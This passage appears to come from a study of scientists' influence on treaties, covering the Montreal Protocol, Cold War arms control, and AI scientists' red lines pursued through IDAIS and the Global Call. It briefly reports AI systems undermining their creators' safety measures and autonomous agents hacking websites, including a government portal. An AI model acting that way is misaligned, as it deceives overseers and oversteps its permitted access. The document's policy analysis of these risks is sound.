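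Article 2 lets the parties adjust the timetable or the size of the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, and under the 1987 text that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adjustment takes effect six months after notification, without ratification, and binds every party, including any that voted against it. To control a new chemical, however, the parties must amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

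| Meeting | Required cut in CFCs for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 per cent from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

The London meeting, which followed the first round of panel reports, added other chemicals by amendment and set up a fund to help developing countries pay to comply. It also changed the voting rule so that an adjustment without consensus would need majorities among both developing and industrial countries. In practice, the parties have adjusted the controls by consensus.

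Three panels now advise the parties, one on the state of the ozone layer, one on the environmental effects of its loss, and one on technology and economics. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) describes the scientific panel, which reports every three or four years and whose co-chairs bring new problems to the parties' meetings. Governments therefore regularly learn from the same body whether their controls are working, in a form they have agreed to consider.

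The panels cannot force the parties to act on their findings. Before the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in November 2026, the panels had reported that the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' declared emissions could account for. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis. They could not agree on how to run additional monitoring stations.

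Independent measurements of the air have exposed a violation that countries' own production reports did not show. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production for years. Other researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

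The parties have also used amendments to go beyond ozone. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to reduce them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Results

Parties have phased out about 99.5 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The latest full scientific assessment, the tenth, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The panel has completed the executive summary of its next assessment, and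 the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered about 27 million square kilometres at its peak. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the Antarctic air, allowed it to grow. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level. In 2009 he and his colleagues simulated a world in which governments never restricted CFCs and production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the world's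 ozone would be gone by 2065.

The Protocol does not count CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, an early decision that now looks like a mistake. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of this material would escape. They now estimate the share at about 3.6 per cent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from the same study that the use of these chemicals as raw materials rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

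## What the five cases have in common and where they differ

In all five negotiations, proposals from scientists reached senior officials. Governments wrote some of these proposals into binding text, cut others down, and in 1963 left one out. The table shows the number of years between each proposal and the signing of the treaty.

| Treaty | What scientists proposed | Route to negotiators | Provision that carries it | What governments dropped | Years | Evidence that scientists mattered |
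|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Unstaffed seismic stations, 1962 | Pugwash conference, then Khrushchev's letters | None | The stations and all inspection | 1, without the proposal | Strong for the letters, weak for the treaty |
| Test ban, 1996 | Worldwide seismic network, 1978 | Official group of experts in Geneva | Protocol, which lists the stations | Little of the seismic design | 18 | Strong for the monitoring, weak for the ban |
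| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Limits on missile defence, 1964 | Soviet colleagues in Moscow, Congress in Washington | Articles I, III and V | A complete ban on defences | 8 | Fairly good in Washington, about one chance in three in Moscow |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A separate ban, with inspection, 1965 | Meselson to Kissinger and Nixon, SIPRI to British ministers | Article I, including toxins | Inspection | 7 | Good for toxins, moderate for the ban |
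| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | An end to CFC releases, 1974 | Scientists and officials in EPA, the State Department and UNEP | Article 2 (cuts) and Article 6 (reviews) | Half of the phase-out, until 1990 | 13 | Strong |

The four proposals that reached a treaty took between seven and eighteen years. Much of that time had little to do with science. The Geneva seismologists, for example, waited a long time for negotiations. A narrow proposal could move much faster, as when Nixon renounced toxins within weeks of Meselson's memorandum.

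Governments were most reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, and none of the four Cold War treaties gave them a right to enter a country. In the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, governments accepted the scientists' principle but applied it less fully than many scientists wanted.

### A failure to set beside them

Five successes cannot show which conditions produced them, because a failure may have met the same conditions. The failed 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy is a useful comparison, because scientists had a larger part in drafting it than in drafting most of the five treaties.

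In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee recruited a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied most of the central idea. The other members included a chemist from Monsanto and an engineer from General Electric. The State Department published their work, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that March.

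The board believed that inspection alone would fail. The same mines, enrichment plants and reactors can be used for both power and bombs, so inspectors would have to follow the uranium through every stage and guess what each government meant to do with it. The board proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Nobody would need to judge a government's intentions, because any national enrichment plant would itself be a violation. If a country seized the Authority's plants, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

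President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He presented this version on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before working out controls. The United Nations commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no treaty followed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

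The plan in the original report would very probably have failed too, although some of the people behind it blamed Baruch, and his veto clause did give Moscow an easy reason to refuse. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and a government that later treated foreign control posts as a cover for spying was unlikely to hand its uranium mines to an international body.

### Which conditions the successes shared

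| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Test ban, 1996 | ABM Treaty | Biological weapons | Ozone | 1946 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed | no | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes, in the United States |
| Access to those who decide | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in Washington only |
| Official mandate | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Political opening | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in Washington only |
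| Low cost to militaries or firms | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | no |
| A way to check compliance | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | yes, on paper |

Scientists did not need to agree about everything. Seismologists divided by nationality over underground tests in 1959, but governments still signed a treaty four years later by leaving those tests out. The delegates in Montreal set the ozone hole aside for a similar reason and relied on the measured build-up of CFCs. In all five cases, however, experts on both sides broadly accepted the particular facts on which the text relied. This narrower condition is also easier to meet, because a historian can choose those facts afterwards.

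Haas notes that when experts split into factions, officials tend to settle the issue on political grounds, which describes the 1963 argument over inspection quotas fairly well. Wider agreement among experts can make a treaty possible. The political scientist Mai'a Cross writes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that states could adopt their first international sanitary rules once scientists had settled, in the late 1890s, whether a microbe or foul air caused cholera. Experts can also agree without tests. Nobody could run an experiment on nuclear war, so the American theory of missile defence was "imaginary", a word Cross takes from Adler, but policymakers treated it as proven.

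Scientists had access to people in power in all five successes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If scientists had such access in 80 per cent of all negotiations, whatever the result, the chance of finding it in all five successes by coincidence would be 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Historians also tend to write about scientists who had access, so the share among the cases they study is probably higher still. Nor do scientists need access on every side. Robinson's history of the biologists' group names nobody the group reached in Moscow, yet the Soviet Union signed the convention.

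An official mandate was neither necessary nor sufficient for scientists to influence governments. Pugwash had no mandate when its members argued for limits on missile defence. The consultants of 1946 had one, as did the experts who met in Geneva in 1958, but governments never built the network the Geneva experts designed. Mandates did lead to more technical detail. The Geneva seismologists could specify stations, data formats and costs because governments had asked them to, and the Montreal Protocol's official panels still supply the figures behind each adjustment. Scientists without a mandate had more effect on what governments thought worth banning.

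Each treaty also followed a political change that scientists had not caused, or had not caused alone. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China before he accepted the limited test ban, and the Cold War had ended before governments negotiated the comprehensive one. In the ozone case, scientists helped bring about the change by discovering the hole. Haas allows for this, since he thinks experts' findings can cause the shock that leads officials to seek advice.

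Cross doubts that crises matter as much as Haas supposes. She argues that uncertainty is normal in world politics, and that officials may consult experts after a crisis without following their advice. She adds that experts may need to establish themselves before a crisis to be heard when one comes. The Geneva group fits this last point well, having met for eighteen years before negotiations began. The 1946 plan shows that it is not enough for one government to be receptive. Hiroshima persuaded many Americans that the world needed international control, while Stalin concluded that he needed a bomb.

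The clearest difference between the successes and the failure is that the successes required the parties to give up little. The 1963 treaty let the armed forces go on testing underground. The ABM Treaty let the Soviet Union keep its defences around Moscow, and few armies valued biological weapons. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, though European producers had more to lose and resisted for longer. The 1996 treaty required the nuclear powers to give up nuclear testing, which they had relied on for decades, and the United States Senate rejected it. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb project, and the United States its monopoly.

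However, the burden a treaty imposes can change during the talks. Negotiators reduced it by dropping whatever the armed forces or companies would not accept, so a finished treaty will usually look like a light burden to those who signed it. Experts can reduce it too, as the technical panel on CFCs did when it found that industry could manage almost without these chemicals.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments will sign a ban they cannot check. It also shows the risk of doing so, since the Soviet Union went on to expand its weapons programme in secret. Demanding too much verification can also do harm, as when the quarrel over inspections helped to keep underground tests legal for another 33 years. The 1946 board's plan dealt with cheating more thoroughly than any of the five treaties does, but that thoroughness was part of what made the plan unacceptable.

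In every success, scientists had access, there was a political opening, and governments had to give up fairly little. Expert agreement, an official mandate and a way to check compliance were each missing from at least one success. The 1946 plan had much of what scientists can provide, including unanimous support from the people who wrote it and a detailed method of control, but there was no political opening in Moscow, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up a lot. We cannot tell from one failure which of these obstacles mattered more. The complete test ban does not settle the question either, because the end of the Cold War both created an opening and made new warheads less valuable to give up.

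Governments are more likely to sign a treaty when they have to give up little, but in such cases they would probably have signed without the scientists' persuasion. This makes it harder to prove that the scientists deserve credit. It is much less of a problem in the ozone case, because until 1974 governments did not know there was anything to agree about.

### Closed states and open ones

Access to policymakers worked differently in Moscow than in Washington. Evangelista's chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) notes that theorists in the 1970s expected contacts across borders to matter mainly in democracies and on issues other than national security. By that reasoning, Soviet security policy should have been the least open to influence from foreign scientists. But Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) argues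 that a network of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989 its members could campaign more freely but were less able to get their policies carried out.

Evangelista's explanation is based on how a state makes decisions. In a closed state, outsiders have few ways to reach decision makers, and officials control them. Documents he found in the Communist Party's archive trace one example. On 5 January 1960 Rotblat wrote to the Soviet Academy proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help with technical disagreements in the test ban talks. The Academy's president then asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and on 23 February the question was on the agenda of its Secretariat, one of the highest bodies in the country. But because power was so concentrated, a leader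 who accepted an idea could put it into effect without a legislature stopping him.

An open state lets almost anyone make a case, so scientists compete with other scientists, companies, the armed forces and members of Congress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the leader of a closed state and an 80 per cent chance of becoming policy if it does, which makes its overall chance 8 per cent. In an open state it has a 90 per cent chance of a hearing, but must then get past the president's advisers, the military and the legislature, with an even chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 11 per cent. Doubling the chance of reaching the leader of the closed state would double the chance of success. In the open state most people already get a hearing, so scientists gain mainly by winning over those who can block them.

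The treaty histories mostly fit the view that a closed state can act on scientists' advice faster than an open one. Velikhov got permission for American seismic stations in Kazakhstan over a weekend, whereas the two houses of Congress took six years to agree on a halt to American tests. But a closed state can act just as quickly on bad advice. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections without having to explain himself to a parliament, and Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to use genetics to develop weapons without facing public opposition.

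Evangelista's best evidence comes from the years when Gorbachev was looking for new ideas, so the leader's character may explain as much as the structure of the state. Secrecy may not be the important feature either. Thatcher governed a democracy, but a British prime minister with a firm majority faces few obstacles, and her government changed its CFC policy soon after a panel of scientists reported.

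### Objections to the theory

Scholars who study epistemic communities tend to choose cases in which experts seem to have won. Cross, who defends the concept, complains that most of the research consists of single case studies, usually of scientists. She cites Anthony Zito, who admitted deliberately picking an easy test, the European Union's policy on acid rain. Haas's own volume was somewhat better, since it included Ikenberry's less favourable findings. Haas also mentions international commodity agreements, where cooperation collapsed after better knowledge convinced governments that they would not all gain, which shows that experts can agree and be heard without producing a treaty.

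A deeper objection is that power and interest decide which experts get a hearing. Haas partly concedes this. He accepts that power limits expert networks, and notes that studies of American science policy had found only slight and passing effects. He also accepts that leaders may ask for advice to justify what they already want, and blame the experts if it goes wrong. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross answers, thinks experts may guide governments on technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but seldom on basic ones. He also suspects that some experts merely reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests, and the seismologists of 1959 are good evidence for his view.

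Haas replies that officials who call in experts for political reasons may lose control of them and end up pursuing unintended goals. On self-interest, he cites atmospheric scientists who stuck to their findings when these threatened their employer's immediate profits. Bethe is a similar case, since he defended the theory of hidden explosions even though he wanted a test ban. These examples do not prove that experts are usually independent, but neither fits Krebs's suspicion.

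Cross answers the charge of weak access by pointing out that many members of epistemic communities work inside governments. This is true of the ozone case, but it brings back the problem that Haas's membership list there included some of the officials whose decisions he wanted to explain. Critics such as James Sebenius, a contributor to the 1992 volume, add that experts get their way by joining coalitions and bargaining, like everyone else. They seem to be right on this point, since American scientists campaigned in Congress against missile defence and environmental lawyers sued over CFCs.

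Scholars can also apply the label "community" after they know who won. Haas's volume guards against this with a rule that researchers establish what members believed before they became involved in policy. For scientists who use models, Haas suggests checking whether the models share the same variables and equations. Claire Dunlop, another critic, objects that Haas does not explain which of the four parts of his definition matters most.

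Cross's 2013 revision responds to both problems. She treats a community as stronger or weaker, instead of present or absent, and expects a more cohesive one to have more influence. She measures cohesion by members' selection and training, how often and how well they meet, their shared professional norms, and their common culture. A researcher can record most of this before knowing the result, which makes it harder to invent a community afterwards. Cross also argues that diplomats, generals and religious leaders can belong to such communities, because professionalism holds the communities together more than science does. She excludes campaigners motivated by moral conviction rather than expertise.

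The test ban and biological cases give only mixed support to Cross's main hypothesis, that more cohesive expert groups have more influence. The Geneva seismologists met for two decades and got their monitoring network. The Pugwash biologists were also a close group who met repeatedly and inspected laboratories together, but they did not get inspectors. Lilienthal's consultants worked and travelled together for weeks in 1946 and reached a unanimous view, but their plan failed. Cross allows for such results because she expects political circumstances to determine how high the barriers to influence are. However, if circumstances can outweigh cohesion this easily, researchers would need many cases with similar barriers to measure the effect of cohesion, and nobody has collected them.

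### What a single case can show

One case can disprove a supposed requirement. The Biological Weapons Convention refutes the claim that governments never sign a ban without verification, and the ABM Treaty refutes the claim that scientists need an official mandate to influence a treaty. But one case cannot show how often scientists influence treaties or which conditions they need.

Studying a single case closely can also reveal a mechanism that a comparison would leave out. A table of outcomes would list the black boxes of 1962 only as a failed proposal, but the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev show how a head of government came to mistake an unofficial idea for an official one.

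Dividing a mechanism into steps also helps historians decide where to look next. For the ABM Treaty, the evidence that Americans persuaded Soviet colleagues is fairly good, but historians have almost nothing on what those colleagues then told Brezhnev and Kosygin. A memorandum from a Moscow archive could therefore do more to settle the case than another American memoir.

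## How far AI scientists' red lines have travelled

In March 2024, twenty-four AI scientists and governance experts, about half of them from China, signed a list of things no AI system should do. They were meeting in Beijing at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that works much as Pugwash did in its early years. Participants come by invitation, agree on a statement and take it to officials. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

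The signatories drew the historical parallel, writing that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. Their proposals can be traced in the same way as the black boxes or the biologists' inspections, but because there is no treaty, nobody can yet say how much they influenced one.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains these prohibitions:

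- Replication and improvement. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Building new systems of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking. No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
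- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

A historian could recognise these ideas in a treaty, but they are not yet precise enough to be written into one. Nobody has defined "unduly" or "substantially". The red lines on cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, which its developers can only find out by testing it, and a system that deceives its testers would be the hardest to test.

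The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Countries would lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

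On the second day the signatories presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers report that officials "expressed enthusiasm", without naming them. One signatory, Fu Ying, was a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories therefore had access to the Chinese government, but the only public evidence of what reached officials comes from the meeting's organisers.

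### What the later statements changed

IDAIS met in Venice in September 2024 and issued its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which called on governments to prepare jointly for emergencies. It proposed that developers be required to demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body would coordinate these authorities and could later set verification standards. The signatories included Ong Chen Hui, an official of Singapore's technology regulator, so the series was by then close to Track 1.5.

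In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concentrated on deception. They wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked for "global verifiable red lines", backed by an international body, and research into systems that are safe by design. They again met senior Chinese officials. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the Beijing list, also discussed safety privately with officials during the same visit.

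The fifth dialogue, held in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with criminals, terrorists and lone attackers who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. The scientists expected people with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. Their statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) prints in English and Chinese, does not use the phrase "red line".

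In Beijing the scientists had written that no system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they reported that some systems could already do work that used to take specialists weeks, and they asked for limits on who could use them. They proposed that governments and developers agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, delay. They wanted the thresholds set in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

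The scientists no longer tried to stop the capability from existing, which might look like a retreat, but they were also asking less of governments. The United States and China both have reason to fear terrorists with engineered viruses, just as the nuclear powers had reason in the 1960s to keep biological weapons from poorer states.

### A deadline of December 2026

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) on 22 September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The four founders of the dialogues signed, as did Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. Most of the serving politicians on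 the published list are legislators.

The Call urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It did not specify the red lines. The campaign gives examples, from launching nuclear weapons to deceiving children, but says that scientists and diplomats must settle the list together. Leaving the list open made the Call easier to sign, but there is less to look for in an official text than with the Beijing list.

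Governments had not reached such an agreement by late November 2026, and none was in sight. As one step towards it, the campaign had suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In its mid-2026 account of progress, the campaign reports a workshop held alongside the summit but does not claim any endorsement. It had also hoped that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would publish an agreed list in July.

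The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, and received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), the recurring themes were unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety, the scientists' priority, first, while only governments, which could act on it, put building their own capacity first.

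The campaign reports contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. It says the same six dangers, including loss of control, autonomous weapons and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, came up "independently" at each workshop. But the campaign's allies organised the workshops and chose many of the guests, so the overlap is weaker evidence than if governments had drawn up their lists separately.

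### Matching words

Many phrases in official documents resemble the scientists' proposals, but some are too old to have come from them. In 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, also non-binding, called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It followed the Beijing meeting by ten days, but American diplomats had been negotiating it for months.

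In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. One was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, whose chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. This link does not show that the idea came from Beijing, because the American company Anthropic had already published its own thresholds in September 2023.

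The UN's scientific panel on AI is a more formal route. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue, to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel can assess the evidence on systems that copy themselves or deceive their testers, but it has no authority to propose a ban. Even a report that discussed red lines at length would show that the idea had spread, not that governments had accepted it. The Global Dialogue, which receives the report, is a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons rather than a negotiation, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* page.

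The campaign says that a different publication, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, did recognise red lines as an emerging concept, but Bengio chairs that report. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda from a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026, has the same problem, because eight of the fourteen members of its steering committee had signed at least one of the IDAIS statements. When the same scientists write both documents, similar wording shows only that their views have not changed.

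The best evidence of AI scientists' influence comes from China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It sees the association as proof that ideas about AI safety can move between political systems without a treaty. Carnegie had expected China's main AI conference to be an early test of the association's influence, and that July the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety.

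By July 2026, President Xi Jinping was telling the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research group that wants a halt to advanced AI development, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to choose the most encouraging ones. The conference's closing statement also included the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

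These words are close to the scientists' own concerns, and the scientists had met Chinese officials at least twice. But almost any government can use the phrase "human control", and the Communist Party has its own reasons for wanting to control powerful technology. There is no evidence comparable to Khrushchev's letter of 1962, in which he said where he had found the idea.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The Global Call cites it as an existing red line.

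There is some evidence for a link to unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had been running a dialogue on military uses of AI since 2019. Fu Ying, who led the Chinese side, therefore took part in talks with American security experts as well as in the scientists' dialogues. Chinese officials who hesitated over the American proposal had someone they trusted to explain the reasoning behind it, as Soviet scientists could on missile defence.

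The evidence that scientists were not the source is stronger. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. None of the five Beijing red lines concerns nuclear command. Washington therefore had the idea, drafted it and pressed for it through official channels, and unofficial talks could at most have made it easier for Beijing to agree. The commitment also required little of the United States or China, as neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

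### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The talks continued after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Shortly before he visited Beijing in May 2026, three American researchers travelled to China to discuss loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went as private individuals and found a basis for a structured dialogue between the two countries. AI was on the agenda when the two presidents met.

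At their next summit, in Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the announcement, which are almost identical, though the White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

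The channel matches part of what the scientists had proposed in Venice, where they called for emergency agreements, incident reporting and contingency plans. Of everything the two governments have announced, it is the closest in substance to the dialogues. However, the governments also had a more immediate reason to set it up. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, one government would need a way to tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, making this argument for the channel. The scientists may have made the idea familiar, but governments have used hotlines since 1963, so officials who had never heard of the Venice statement could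 easily have thought of it.

The channel also prohibits nothing. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, said its value would depend on how the text defined an incident and who answered at each end. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved",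 which is a much narrower promise. It would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let machines choose every target, which the first version might forbid.

The Chinese side did not confirm either version in detail. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". The understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it rests on one official's account. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which rules out the audits and market sanctions in the Beijing statement.

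### Autonomous weapons

AI researchers have been asking for a ban on autonomous weapons for much longer. At a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015, they released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. Russell, one of its leading supporters, had spoken to diplomats in Geneva that April.

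Those diplomats had been discussing the subject since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, so the letter did not put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Article 36, a British campaign group, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. But a small committee of roboticists and philosophers had been asking for controls since 2009 and had joined the international campaign that got governments talking. Scientists have a fairly good claim to have helped start the discussion, though the 2015 signatories joined it late.

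Scientists have succeeded through the convention before. In 1995 its parties added a protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But the parties decide by consensus, so Russia or any other opponent can block a new protocol. The parties set up an official group of experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked it to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, and to report to the review conference due in late 2026. Outside the convention, the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia against.

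António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had also set a 2026 deadline for a treaty banning weapons that work without human control. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, mentions that he was still asking for a ban in November 2026. A new protocol enters into force only six months after twenty states have accepted it, so even a complete text from the review conference could not have bound any state by the end of the year. A decision to open negotiations would bring the parties only to the stage that the nuclear test ban reached in 1958.

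### The step each proposal has reached

| Proposal | Who made it first | Furthest step by late 2026 | Binding international text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncontrolled replication, power seeking or deception | Scientists, Beijing, 2024 | Signatories presented it to Chinese officials; leaders speak of "human control" in general | None |
| No AI help with weapons of mass destruction | Scientists, Beijing, 2024 | Same | None on AI, but the biological and chemical conventions ban the weapons |
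| Testing before release, above agreed thresholds | Companies and scientists, 2023–2026 | Voluntary company promises; some national laws | None |
| Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Global Call, 2025 | Workshops with diplomats | None |
| A channel for AI incidents | Governments and scientists | Announced by the United States and China, September 2026 | None |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Governments, 2022 | Statement by Biden and Xi, 2024 | None |
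| Ban on autonomous weapons | Roboticists and campaigners, 2009–2013 | Official talks on elements of an instrument | None in force |

The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains none of the scientists' red lines. California's AI safety law comes closer. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that the state requires companies to report serious safety incidents, including loss of control of a model. These reports go to the authorities after something has gone wrong, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted to forbid systems that could cause such incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, signed the Global Call, but the legislature had passed the law before that campaign began.

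The Beijing list is less than three years old, so little can be concluded yet from the absence of a treaty. The historical proposals that ended up in treaties took between seven and eighteen years to get there. The campaign against autonomous weapons is now well within that range. Its supporters have a forum, an official group of experts and a large majority in the General Assembly, but they lack the consent of the states they most need. The commitment on nuclear launch took only two years to get from the Western powers to China, and governments wrote it.

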